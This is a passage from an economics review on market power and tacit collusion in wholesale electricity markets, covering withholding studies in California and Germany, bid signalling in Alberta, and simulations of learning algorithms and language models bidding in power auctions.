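Some economists doubted that the companies had withheld at all. Hogan and Harvey objected in two 2001 papers, *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding* and *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California*, that researchers who rely on simulated costs can mistake operating constraints and scarcity for withholding. A gas plant may need hours to start, so an owner who expects only a brief price spike may sensibly leave it off. When capacity is short, the price can rise above every plant's running cost even if nobody is withholding. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* adds that nobody would build a power station if prices never exceeded the running cost of the most expensive one.

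Mansur's *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* supports part of the objection with evidence from the market that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. By the usual method, production there cost 13 to 21% more in the first summer after restructuring than it would have under competition. Mansur concluded that the method overstates the loss because it ignores such operating constraints. This applies most directly to estimates of wasted production cost, and in California that waste was a small part of what buyers overpaid.

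Borenstein and colleagues had tried to account for both start-up costs and scarcity. They estimated total start-up costs over the 29 months at about $39 million, less than 1% of the amount they attributed to market power. In both winters, prices from December to April, when demand was low and water plentiful, were within 2% of the benchmark on average, which would be unlikely if the benchmark omitted a large cost. They accounted for scarcity by setting the competitive price at the legal cap whenever simulated demand exceeded the available supply.

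Joskow and Kahn answered the scarcity argument with their output data. If capacity had been short, the gas plants should have been running at full output, and many were not. Joskow and Kahn accepted some of the criticisms and changed their calculations, for example by cutting the allowance for reserves from 10% of demand to 3% and selecting high-price hours by the real-time price instead of the day-ahead price. The gap remained after these changes.

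Breakdowns are harder to rule out because an owner can fake them. If breakdowns had caused the whole unexplained gap, the plants would have been out of service 15 to 24% of the time, compared with about 7.5% historically. Such a high rate is especially doubtful for June, when the units should have just come back from spring maintenance.

But the result depends on which units are counted. When Joskow and Kahn included only units that produced something in the same hour, the June gap in the south fell from 3,913 MW to 1,770 MW, not far above the 1,326 MW that reserves could explain. In August, the gap fell slightly below the reserve figure. Most of the unexplained gap therefore came from units that were completely off, and public data do not show whether those units were broken.

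Hogan and Harvey also challenged the comparison with Duke, arguing that AES had sold even more in advance, yet its plants were out of service unusually often. Joskow and Kahn replied that AES had a different kind of contract, which let another company, Williams, use the plants, decide how much they produced and profit from high prices. If so, Williams had a reason to withhold that Duke lacked.

Joskow and Kahn complained, fairly, that their critics raised uncertainties without offering their own estimate. But the uncertainties are large. In August 2000, the actual price averaged $166. Borenstein and colleagues put the competitive price at $76, which implies a markup of $90, while Joskow and Kahn put it at $105 if permits cost $35 a pound, which implies a markup of $61. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the effects of confusion, poor judgement and flaws in the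 market's design. The evidence that sellers raised prices substantially is much stronger than the evidence for any exact share, such as 50%.

### Germany, 2019 to 2024

Xu and colleagues included hedge contracts in their measurement. They studied 40 German units that burn lignite, hard coal or gas, hour by hour over six years. For each unit, they calculated when an owner with no influence on the price would have run it, given its fuel, carbon and start-up costs and its minimum output. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about costs and efficiency, and kept only the hours in which at least 95% of the calculations agreed.

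The units behaved as predicted about 82.5% of the time. They stood idle when they should have run 8% of the time, and ran when they should have been idle 9.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues then estimated what the owner would have gained by withholding one megawatt:

*s* × (*q* − *h*) − (*P* − *c*).

Here *s* is the rise in price for each megawatt withheld, *q* − *h* is again the company's unhedged output, and *P* − *c* is the margin that the withheld megawatt would have earned. If *s* is €0.008 and the company has 800 MW unhedged, the higher price brings in about €6 for each megawatt withheld. After subtracting the lost margin, the company gains about €5 if that margin is €1 and loses about €94 if it is €100. With its signs reversed, the formula gives the gain from push-in, Xu and colleagues' term for running a unit at a loss to lower the price.

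For each extra euro of net gain, the odds that a unit stood idle when it should have run rose by about 1%, and the odds of push-in rose by 0.3%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The chance of suspected withholding was 24% when the owner had nothing to gain and 71% when it stood to gain €200 per megawatt. The chance of push-in rose from 28% to 44% over the same range.

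Withholding was profitable in only 18% of the hours studied, and the gain exceeded €32 in just 1%. The predicted chance of withholding was 30% at a gain of €32, only slightly higher than at no gain. It was still 11% when withholding would have cost the owner €94 per megawatt. Many units were therefore idle for reasons other than market power.

Still, in 10 of the 15 companies, both suspected withholding and suspected push-in increased with the incentive, and in the other five, one of them did. Xu and colleagues estimate that the output withheld or pushed in was equivalent to about 4% of Germany's annual demand. On average, withholding raised the hourly price by €4 and push-in lowered it by €3.

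Most inputs to these calculations are estimates. Xu and colleagues derived running costs from fuel prices and each plant's assumed efficiency. They estimated *s* from how prices rose with the demand left after wind and solar, separately for periods with different fuel prices. They had no data on contracts, so they assumed that each company had sold in advance its average output for the month, with separate averages for peak and off-peak hours. Both effects remained statistically significant when they assumed that companies had sold only 70% of this amount in advance, or none.

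In one of these checks, Xu and colleagues assumed no hedging at all and measured the strongest push-in effect, 0.4% per euro, even though an unhedged company never gains from a lower price. They read this as a sign that companies do hedge, but some of the apparent response to incentives may instead be error in the benchmark. The formula includes the unit's own margin, and a small error in estimated cost is most likely to cause a false alarm when a unit is close to breaking even. The 95% rule reduces this problem but cannot remove it if the cost estimates are wrong in all the runs.

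Other choices make the estimates too low. Xu and colleagues accepted every reported outage as genuine and did not count units that ran below full output as withheld.

### When cross-border lines fill up

Withholding should be more profitable when Germany can import little extra power, because full transmission lines shrink the market. Xu and Stiewe (2026), in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*, tested this with 25 coal and gas units in 2022–2024. For each hour they measured headroom, which is how much more power Germany could have imported or exported. When import headroom was already scarce, losing another gigawatt of it raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15%. Losing a gigawatt of export headroom when it was scarce raised the odds of push-in by 16%, because fewer foreign buyers could absorb the extra power and the German price fell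 further.

For a unit with a 50% chance of deviating from the benchmark, these effects amount to about four percentage points. Xu and Stiewe also corrected for some of the orders that grid operators give plants to change their output, which the earlier study did not do.

Withholding can use up headroom by drawing in imports, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Xu and Stiewe therefore used only the changes in headroom that came from wind, sunshine and demand in neighbouring countries. Without this step, they found no significant link between import headroom and withholding. They also sorted the hours into ten groups by headroom. The odds of push-in were 69% higher in the group with the least export headroom than in a middle group. The differences for withholding were not significant, so the evidence for push-in is firmer.

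Errors in identifying withholding could also produce such a pattern. Expensive gas plants often run when imports are high. If Xu and Stiewe underestimated these plants' costs, the plants would appear to withhold when import headroom was low. Some units deviated from the benchmark so often that Xu and Stiewe suspect errors, although leaving out any single unit did not materially change the results.

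## Signs of tacit collusion among human traders

Puller found that California's sellers withheld about as much as independent companies would. Researchers have looked in several other markets for signs that people coordinated their bids without agreeing to, and some have found them. Many of these studies test whether a seller could have earned more by bidding lower, given its rivals' bids. A seller acting alone would have bid lower in that case, so one that didn't must have had another reason to keep its price up, possibly that it expected its rivals to retaliate.

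Firms B and D, which shared the market at $140 in the earlier example, would fail this test because either could have earned $9,750 more in that hour by asking $139. A firm that withholds the amount that maximizes its own profit would pass, no matter how high the resulting price.

### Why the test rarely settles the question

The test misses collusion when sellers coordinate on the most profitable of several equilibria, because each seller is already doing the best it can against the others. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) explains this in a review of the research.

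Comparing a firm's bids with the bids that would have earned it the most can wrongly suggest collusion. Some firms in Texas missed profits, and the amount they missed was linked to how sophisticated their managers were. A researcher who does not know a firm's hedge contracts also cannot be sure which bid would have been most profitable.

Signs that have pointed to cartels in other industries, such as unusually steady prices, are not much help in electricity markets, where prices jump whenever a power station fails or demand surges. In theory, more useful signs would be sellers that swap roles, as in Fabra's model, or offers bunched at a high price above a steep gap in the bid stack.

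Few cases have ended in a finding of collusion. Brown and colleagues cite one from Italy, where three generators in Campania were fined in 2012 for colluding over voltage support, a service that keeps the grid stable. They had taken turns winning the auction, and were accused of keeping plants out of the day-ahead market to create a need for the service.

### England and Wales, Spain and Germany

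Sweeting (2007) applied the profit test to the England and Wales market in the second half of the 1990s. *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) reports that Sweeting raised and lowered the offers of individual generating units by a fixed percentage, held demand and rivals' offers fixed, and recalculated the owner's profit. The two largest generators could have earned more by lowering their offers.

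That fits collusion, but it also fits a large generator acting alone, giving up profit today to raise the price of its next hedge contracts. Macatangay (2002) found that the two largest companies' offers depended on each other between April 1996 and March 1997 in a way that other sellers' offers did not. This makes coordination somewhat more likely, although two companies much larger than the rest also share incentives that small sellers lack.

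Fabra and Toro (2005) searched Spain's daily electricity prices from 1998 for price wars. They drew on a model by Green and Porter (1984), in which colluding firms respond to any unexplained fall in price with a price war. Spanish prices switched between two regimes, as in the model. The chance that a price war would begin depended on the two main companies' market shares, revenues and contract positions.

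The link with market shares fits the theory, since a company that loses customers has reason to suspect its rival. The link with contracts is harder to interpret, because more hedging could lower prices without any retaliation.

Heim and Götz (2021) studied the German auctions in which grid operators pay plants to hold capacity in reserve. Prices rose steeply without a matching rise in costs, and they found evidence of collusion in the bids. These auctions were pay-as-bid, the format that makes collusion harder in Fabra's model. But some of the sellers were pivotal, so they could raise the price without colluding. In their review, Brown and colleagues list the case only as an example of possible collusion.

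### Alberta's anonymous offers

The most detailed evidence comes from Alberta, Canada, which holds an hourly uniform-price auction. Five companies controlled about 65% of capacity there in 2013, and offers could range from C$0 to C$999.99 per megawatt-hour. Companies had to recover the cost of building their plants from the auction price, so the market monitor allowed them to bid far above cost independently. The dispute was therefore about whether they had acted together.

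From July 2000 to May 2017, Alberta's grid operator published every offer in its Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after the end of each hour. It withheld the sellers' names for 60 days. Companies could change their prices for an hour until two hours before it began. For example, offers for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. became public at about 6:10, so rivals could first respond in the hour that began at 9 a.m.

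In August 2013, the monitor alleged that companies were using this document to coordinate, and cited ten days as examples. The monitor said the companies were "tagging" their offers, which means pricing them in a pattern that rivals could recognise.

Such a signal could help rivals judge whether a company will keep its offers high. Suppose a large company moves several of its units from a low price to one just under the cap. This removes cheap supply from the bid stack and leaves a large price gap below a block of expensive offers. Rivals can gain by raising their own offers to just below that block, but they risk being undercut if the company lowers its offers again. They cannot judge that risk well if the expensive offers are anonymous, but they can raise their prices with more confidence if a pattern shows that the offers belong to a company that usually leaves them in place all day. The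 first company also benefits, because it earns the higher price on whatever it still sells and has not hedged.

Brown and Eckert describe a day that fits this account. On 8 March 2013, Capital Power kept 467 MW at prices between $974 and $980. TransCanada began the day with low offers, and by early evening it had moved 320 MW to prices between $835 and $950. The market price peaked at $850 that night.

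### Could rivals recognise each other, and did they respond?

The monitor did not publish the patterns, but *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) identified two. TransCanada's pattern was in the cents of its offer prices. On the first day of the month, its prices ended in .06, .15, .24 and so on, in nine-cent steps. The starting point changed each day, and the cycle began again on the eighth. About 86% of TransCanada's offers above $100 followed this pattern between January 2011 and June 2013. A rival who assumed that every matching offer was TransCanada's would have been right 82 to 87% of the time.

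In about 10% of hours, Capital Power used a pattern of at least four offers exactly one dollar apart. ATCO, another of the five large companies, could have identified these offers correctly 80% of the time. The other large companies would have been right only about a third of the time, because ATCO's own offers often looked the same.

The patterns in companies' offers may have innocent explanations. People in the industry told Brown and Eckert that a company might use a pattern to find its own offers quickly in public data, or that a bored trader might invent one. TransCanada used its pattern in nearly every hour, so the pattern could show who was bidding but not when the company meant to keep prices high. Capital Power used its pattern more selectively. In peak hours, it offered over 75% of its electricity below $800 when it didn't use the pattern, compared with about 45% when it did.

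To see whether companies act on recognising a rival, Brown and colleagues looked at what happened after rivals suddenly changed how much electricity they offered at prices above $100. Four hours later, the earliest response that the published offers allowed, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely than otherwise to make a similar change, and Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely. The average likelihood of such a change was about 12% for ATCO and 6% for Capital Power.

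TransCanada tended to respond after three hours, too soon for it to have used the published offers. Neither ATCO nor TransCanada was more likely to make such a change after Capital Power used its pattern. Companies evidently learned from the published offers, but there is less evidence that they treated the pattern as an invitation.

### Profits that the companies passed up

Brown and Eckert applied the profit test to offers made in Alberta in 2013. For each hour, they compared the expected profit from a company's actual offers with the expected profit from up to 31 alternatives, allowing for uncertainty about demand and wind. ATCO's offers were consistent with a company acting alone, but Capital Power and TransCanada could both have earned more with different offers.

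In the quarter of hours with the least spare capacity, Capital Power passed up about $13,900 an hour in profit on days when it used its pattern and $8,100 on other days. Its average profit was roughly $120,000 an hour. Start-up costs did not explain the difference. Even a simple change, cutting its high offers by $200 in every hour, would have raised its average profit when capacity was tight.

TransCanada may simply have failed to find the most profitable alternative strategy, which sometimes meant cutting prices by $500 or more in one hour and raising them by as much in the next.

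The case against Capital Power is stronger but has gaps. The company also gave up profit on days without the pattern, and the amounts it gave up did not change measurably after the monitor's allegations. Brown and Eckert had no contract data, but they estimated from Capital Power's bids that it had hedged over 90% of its output in most hours. If so, the auction price made little difference to its immediate profit, and it may have been trying to raise the price of its next contracts, as the English generators may have done.

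### What followed in Alberta

TransCanada dropped its pattern in August 2013, when the monitor published its allegations. In *Information and Transparency*, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023) tested how much harder it then became to identify rivals from their offers. They trained standard machine-learning programs on offers at least 60 days old, whose owners were public by then, and used the programs to identify who had made the current, anonymous offers. Before August 2013, the programs were right 86% of the time on average. Companies then spread their prices more widely, and accuracy fell below 50% in some cases. It recovered once the programs were trained on the new offers.

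The monitor asked for publication to end, and the case went to a hearing of the Alberta Utilities Commission. An early version of *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, was part of the evidence. Olmstead and Ayres worked for the monitor. The three used confidential records of when companies changed their offers between 2010 and 2015 to recalculate each hour's price as if nobody had changed an offer price after seeing the last published offers before the deadline. On average, those changes had raised the price by $2.48, or about 4.2%, which cost consumers about $1.14 billion over six years.

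This estimate does not depend on collusion. A rival's very high offer suggests that it has hedged little and would welcome a high price, which helps a company acting alone decide how far to raise its own offer. Brown and colleagues criticised the method because it assumes that companies would have made the same first offers if they had been unable to revise them. Companies may also have changed some offers in response to other news, such as a breakdown.

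In May 2017, the commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the offers. The majority concluded that publication had increased market power in some conditions and could be used for signalling, but found that the evidence did not show coordination "in any specific instance". The companies and the monitor had argued mainly about how publication affected each company's own market power, and their data analysis did not cover the patterns. The studies of Alberta described here use bids from before 2017, so they do not show whether prices fell after publication stopped.

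Colombia's decision to delay the release of information on rivals' bids offers a more direct test of what happens when sellers lose such data. Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues found in *Relational Collusion in the Colombian Electricity Market* that some companies' bids fell sharply right after the announcement, before the delay took effect. A company that used the data only to plan its own bids had no reason to change its bids while it was still receiving the data. But collusion depends on being able to punish rivals later, so the prospect of losing the data could end it at once. The announcement may also have warned companies that the regulator was watching them, which would give even a company acting alone a reason to bid lower.

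### Public data and repeated meetings

Bidding programs could coordinate as these traders may have done only if they had access to their rivals' bids and repeatedly bid against the same rivals.

Companies need quick access to rivals' bids mainly to follow a rival's lead on the same day, as TransCanada may have done. They can retaliate later, since even a price war two months later would deter a patient seller. The Italian companies managed with old data because the operator published bids with a delay, and their bids in one week were related to those of two weeks earlier. Australia, which reformed its disclosure rules in 2025, has published offers with the companies' names after one day, according to Brown and Eckert.

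Removing company names from offer data is a weak safeguard when the rest of the data is detailed. Among Alberta's offers above $100, a block of 51 MW belonged to Capital Power 92% of the time, and a block of 230 MW always belonged to TransAlta. These sizes may just reflect the capacity of each company's plants, but a program could learn to identify the companies from them even if nobody meant them as a signal.

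However, hiding the data has a drawback. In a model by Holmberg and Wolak, sellers who compete only once charge smaller markups when they have better shared information about costs. That benefit is less certain when the same few companies compete every hour. Two companies dominated the market in England and Wales, two others dominated Spain's, three took part in the Italian cartel, and the Alberta monitor's concerns centred on three.

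The frequency of auctions may also matter. In their review, Brown and colleagues cite a model by Kremer, Weiner and Winter (2017) in which more frequent auctions make collusion more likely. Australia's auctions are twelve times as frequent as Alberta's were.

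## Simulated electricity markets in which algorithms learn to bid

A learning agent finds its bidding rule by trial and error. Unlike the traders in Alberta, it starts with no knowledge of price wars. Researchers study this learning process in simulated markets, where several programs bid against each other thousands of times. Prices in these markets usually settle above the competitive level, and most of the dispute is about why. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, they may simply have market power, or they may have stopped experimenting before they found a better bid.

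### How a program learns what to bid

Much of this research uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each bid in each situation. After each bid, it uses the resulting profit to update the estimate.

Take firms B and D from the earlier example, which both have a cost of $60 and compete for the 250 MW that wind and firm A leave over. Suppose each firm's program can ask only $100, $120 or $140. B's profit in one hour then depends on both bids:

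| B asks | D asks $100 | D asks $120 | D asks $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $120 | $0 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| $140 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

In a single auction, the only stable outcome is that both ask $100, although both would earn twice as much at $140.

B's program remembers the last market price and updates its table with this rule:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation).

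The learning rate, *α*, determines how far one result moves the estimate, and *δ* is the discount factor. Suppose *α* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.9 and the last price was $140. For that price, the program's table has an estimate of $80,000 for bidding $140 again and $78,000 for bidding $120. The program tries $120 while D bids $140, and earns $15,000. The market price is now $120, and the highest estimate in the table for that price is $60,000. The new estimate for bidding $120 when the last price was $140 is therefore 0.9 × 78,000 + 0.1 × (15,000 + 0.9 × 60,000), or $77,100.

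The estimate has fallen by $900, even though undercutting earned $5,000 more than sharing the market would have. It fell because the $60,000 reflects poor profits in earlier auctions that followed a price of $120. If D's program tends to bid $100 after a low price, B's table will come to include the cost of that response, although the rule contains no reference to D or to a threat.

Most of the time, the program makes the bid with the highest estimated value. In a small share of auctions it bids at random, because it cannot learn the value of a bid it never makes. Researchers call this exploration and usually reduce it as training continues. When several programs learn in the same market, each one's estimates go out of date as the others change their bids.

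Much of the concern that such programs might collude comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). In the study, Q-learning programs set prices in a standard model of repeated price competition, not an electricity auction. The programs consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They responded to a price cut with a limited period of low prices, then gradually returned to the high price, even when the firms' costs or demand differed.

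The programs learned slowly. In the main experiment, each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so its table had 3,375 entries. It needed roughly a million rounds to settle, which would take about nine and a half years at one round every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a later critique in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a firm. It also objects that the competitors in these experiments all commit to the same algorithm and start at the same moment. A firm could save time by training its program in a simulated market, but real rivals might respond differently from the simulated ones.

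### Batteries and collusion by mistake

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied Q-learning to electricity storage. In their model, a few companies each operate a fleet of batteries and use a program to decide when to buy and sell. The program's only inputs are past market prices and its own payoffs, and its only instruction is to maximise profit. Batteries earn money from the price gap between cheap and expensive hours, so companies can increase their joint profits by trading less, which keeps the gap wide. The programs quickly learned what looked like this strategy. Profits rose above the competitive level, and the outcome left society worse off.

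Abada and Lambin suggest that the programs reached these outcomes because they had explored too little. They call the outcomes "seemingly collusive" because the programs may not have been punishing each other.

The example of B and D shows how this can happen. Suppose B's program has no memory, so it cannot respond to anything D did in the last auction. Its estimate for each bid is then just a running average of the hourly profit from that bid. The estimate is $10,000 for a bid of $140 but only $6,000 for a bid of $120, because D was often asking $100 when B's program tried $120. D now always asks $140, so a bid of $120 would earn $15,000, but the program's estimate for that bid doesn't reflect this yet. Each time the program tries $120, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards $15,000, and after six tries it passes $10,000.

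If the program explores in 1% of auctions and picks one of the three bids at random, it takes about 1,800 auctions to try a given bid six times. At 0.1%, it takes about 18,000. If exploration ends sooner, B keeps asking $140, and D's program may be stuck in the same way. The price is then as high as under tacit collusion, although neither program could punish the other. The profit test that researchers applied to human traders would flag both firms.

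*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) studies this mechanism directly, though not in an electricity market. It first analyses two memoryless Q-learning programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing but both do better if both cooperate. Under some technical assumptions, the programs never learn to compete if exploration fades too quickly. If exploration stays at a constant rate forever, they do not end up cooperating.

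Abada and colleagues then simulated firms that choose how much to produce and remember the last price. They let exploration fall to a final rate of 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and found that programs that explored more cooperated less. The apparent collusion disappeared when the researchers used three more sophisticated learning methods, including an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses the action and another estimates its value. The actor-critic program also consistently earned more than a Q-learning program when the two competed, so a manager would have good reason to switch to it. Abada and colleagues suggest that if competing firms all choose overly simple algorithms, that choice may itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

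These results weaken a claim Abada and Lambin made in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an earlier conference version of the battery study. They argued that the excess profits in their simulation were a lower bound because the algorithm was so simple. If better algorithms explore more effectively and compete harder, the excess may be smaller in practice.

Not all high prices in these experiments are mistakes, since the programs in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues did respond to price cuts. But *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, so researchers have to examine how the programs respond when a rival cuts its price.

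The mistake may also be easier to avoid in electricity markets. In Australia, offers become public after a day, so a program could calculate what B would have earned at $120 without bidding $120. It would need much less exploration to learn that undercutting is profitable. The same data would also make it easier to identify and punish a rival that undercuts.

### Remedies in the battery market

In the conference version, Abada and Lambin first added a player, possibly a regulator, that traded in the market to maximise the benefit to society or to reduce excess profits. To their surprise, this player hardly restrained the other programs.

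Two other remedies worked better. In one, a transmission system operator or another regulated company traded while the programs were still learning, to steer them away from collusive behaviour. Early intervention makes sense if the problem is poor exploration, because a program that has stopped exploring no longer tests whether a different bid would earn more.

The other remedy was to give each small unit its own algorithm instead of having one program run a whole fleet. The units then behaved more competitively, as the theory of storage ownership predicts. The 2023 paper also reports that both decentralised learning and intervention during learning can bring the market close to the best outcome for society. Abada and Lambin acknowledge that these measures may be hard to introduce. Decentralisation would mean breaking up the control of fleets, and intervention would require the operator to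 know when companies' programs are learning.

### Four generators on a small network

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, reports the most detailed search for tacit collusion in a simulated electricity auction. It simulates four generators, with a combined capacity of 157 MW, on a network of seven nodes connected by power lines. Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW and does not respond to price. The generators' costs per megawatt-hour are all €20, range from €10 to €30, or range from €1 to €40. The paper tests every combination of demand and costs with and without limits on the lines, which makes 18 market settings.

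Each generator's offer starts near its true cost and rises in 12 equal steps. The generator's program sets only how steeply the offer rises. With a slope of 120, a generator whose cost is €20 offers the first twelfth of its capacity at €25 and the last at €135. After each auction, the program receives the generator's output and profit and the price at every node, but not rivals' bids. It can base its next offer on a record of recent auctions.

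The programs use TD3, an actor-critic method. In each setting they took part in 100,000 auctions, almost a year's worth if one were held every five minutes. They bid at random in the first 4,000 and then gradually stopped exploring. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured the results over the last 10,000.

Without line limits, markups were generally modest and followed no clear pattern. No generator was pivotal in these settings, because even if the largest had withdrawn when demand was 96 MW, the other three could have supplied 115 MW. With line limits, markups were much higher. They rose with demand and were larger when the generators had similar costs, which means a low-cost rival held prices down somewhat.

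Transmission lines at full capacity can give a generator market power without any collusion, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three of the settings, all with line limits, for further tests. They chose settings where prices were fairly stable, the generators were not all bidding at the upper limit, and at least one generator could have earned more by changing its bid.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou first tested for punishment by forcing one generator to make the offer that would earn it the most against its rivals' latest bids, while the rivals' programs kept running as before. If the programs were colluding, the rivals should lower their bids, make the deviation unprofitable, and later return to their old bids.

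They then trained the programs again with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits, so the programs had neither the information nor the incentive to punish a rival. If punishment had sustained the high prices, these programs should have bid lower and not responded to a forced deviation.

The last test replaced the learned strategies with best responses. Starting from the learned bids, the generators took turns switching to their most profitable offer given the others' current offers, for many rounds. If the learned bids were collusive, the first generators to switch should gain, but profits should eventually fall below their level under the learned bids.

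| Setting, all with line limits | Response to a forced deviation | Effect of removing memory and patience | Effect of switching to best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, costs €1–40 | Rivals cut their bids, then returned to them | Response disappeared; bids did not generally fall | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, costs €10–30 | Two of three rivals cut their bids sharply, which was enough to hurt the deviator | Response disappeared; bids did not generally fall | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
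| Medium demand, costs €1–40 | No clear response; the deviator kept its gain | Bids stayed close to their earlier level | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in both low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute high prices in the medium-demand setting to ordinary market power caused by line limits. The generator that did not join the punishment may have left it to the other two, whose lower bids were enough on their own.

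### How strong is the evidence of collusion?

The results from programs without memory are the hardest to reconcile with collusion. If the threat of punishment had kept prices high, these programs should have bid lower because they could not punish, but they did not do so consistently. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou explain that transmission line limits make high bids profitable even for programs that ignore the future. That is plausible, but it means punishment may have added little to the price buyers paid.

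The rivals' response may also not have been punishment. A generator that loses sales to a cheaper rival may lower its bid just to win them back. A program without memory cannot do this either, so the disappearance of the response does not show whether the rivals were punishing the generator that undercut them or trying to regain sales.

Poor exploration is another possible explanation. When the generators switched to best responses, profits in the low-demand settings fell below the learned level, which suggests that the learned bids were higher than independent sellers would sustain in a single auction. Yet the programs with almost no memory made broadly similar bids, which the threat of punishment cannot explain. These programs may have been stuck at high bids, like B's program in the example. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not vary the amount of exploration, so their results do not show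 whether this was the cause.

The simulated market also makes collusion easier than it would be in practice. Demand, costs and line capacities never change within a setting, so once exploration has ended, the price can only fall because another generator has changed its bid. In a real auction, more wind or lower demand could also cause a fall in price, and that uncertainty is the main obstacle to collusion between patient sellers.

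Training gives the programs another advantage. They use only their own records when they bid, but the networks that evaluate their bids during training can use joint information about the market. Independent rivals would not normally have this information, although a software provider that trained programs for several of them might.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that restricting each program to a choice of slope makes it harder for the programs to find a way to collude, so if they collude under this restriction, they should also collude with more flexible bids. But more flexible programs would have more ways to undercut each other and many more bids to coordinate, so they might never reach the same arrangement.

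Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a network adapted from one that other researchers had designed so that strong collusion could arise, and they chose the settings that looked most suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion is. They describe their results as an alarm bell, not as conclusive. The experiment does show that programs can learn to answer a rival's price cut with lower bids without being told to. How often this happens in real markets depends on which programs companies use, how they train them and what data they feed them, which a simulation cannot reveal.

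### Larger markets with separate learners

In *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), each generator's program learns only from that generator's profits, with no joint information in training. The main test uses a model of the British grid with 66 generators and 29 nodes, and a year of real demand data. Pan and colleagues trained the programs on 329 days and evaluated them on the other 36.

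In the day-ahead auction, each program chose how far above cost to bid, and all the learning methods settled on bids of about 1.5 times cost. In models of Australia's National Electricity Market and a standard test system, bids were lower, at 1.07 to 1.29 times cost.

Pan and colleagues then changed one British generator's bid at a time. None of the changes earned more than the learned bids, and the best results came from bids of 1.5 to 1.7 times cost. The programs had learned roughly the markup that was best for each generator acting alone, but total profit would have been higher if all 66 had bid twice their cost.

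The programs did not find the joint gain from much higher bids, partly because none of them could detect it from its own results. A nuclear plant, for example, almost never sets the price, so raising its bid alone changes very little. The programs also mostly tried bids around 1.5 times cost, and they were very unlikely to all try much higher bids at the same time.

The gap was even larger in the auction for reserves, where the operator pays generators to keep capacity available. If all the generators had raised their reserve bids to £150 per megawatt-hour, they would have earned £9.05 million more a day. If only one generator had raised its bid, it would have gained at most £0.08 million a day. The programs earned between £0.56 million and £3.69 million more a day than if they had bid at cost.

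In the real-time balancing market, bids fell during training because a generator that raised its bid often lost output to its rivals. Bids ended at 1.24 to 1.40 times cost with three of the four learning methods, and at 1.04 times cost with the fourth, which trained one neural network for all the generators. Sharing a network loosely resembles rivals using the same software. The same algorithm with separate networks led to higher bids in both the balancing and day-ahead markets. But the shared network still learned from each generator's own profit, so these results do not show how software would bid if it maximised the generators' joint profit.

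The study also offers only limited reassurance about tacit collusion. In the day-ahead market, the programs see the demand forecast and the state of their own plant, but not past prices or rivals' bids, so they cannot tell when a rival has undercut them. The design therefore rules out the kind of behaviour the Danish researchers were looking for. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the learned strategies as predictions of what real companies would do.

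*Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in storage. It simulates 48 identical batteries with a total capacity of 2,400 MW in a system with a lot of wind and solar power. The number of owners varies from one to 48, and each owns an equal share of the batteries. Each battery's strategy depends on the time of day, week and year, how far demand is from its usual level, and how much energy the battery holds.

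A single owner charged and discharged the batteries more slowly than a planner acting for society would, so prices varied more and both storage revenue and fuel costs were higher. As the number of owners grew, revenue and fuel costs gradually approached the planner's level. The programs could not see what their rivals had done, so this was ordinary market power rather than collusion. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) describes the same kind of withholding among households that trade solar power and stored energy on a local platform.

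Brock and colleagues wanted to calculate where such a market would settle, not to imitate how a company would learn. They use the market model to calculate how a small change in strategy would affect profit, which a real bidder could only estimate. They also leave out transmission limits, which can add to market power, and hedge contracts, which usually reduce it.

Learning programs may also learn to profit without bidding high. Pan and colleagues simulated a local market in which the network operator pays companies that control batteries to relieve overloaded lines. The programs kept their bids close to the minimum price but planned to charge at times that put more load on the congested line, so the operator had to buy more relief. With 24 companies, the share of periods in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. Most of the effect disappeared when the operator excluded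 this extra charging when calculating how much relief it needed.

### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid without long training in the market. It receives a written description of the auction and its recent results, and replies with a bid. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an electricity auction so far. The experiment simulates a local market in which ten households sell surplus solar power to ten others, and the model gpt-5-mini bids for all 20.

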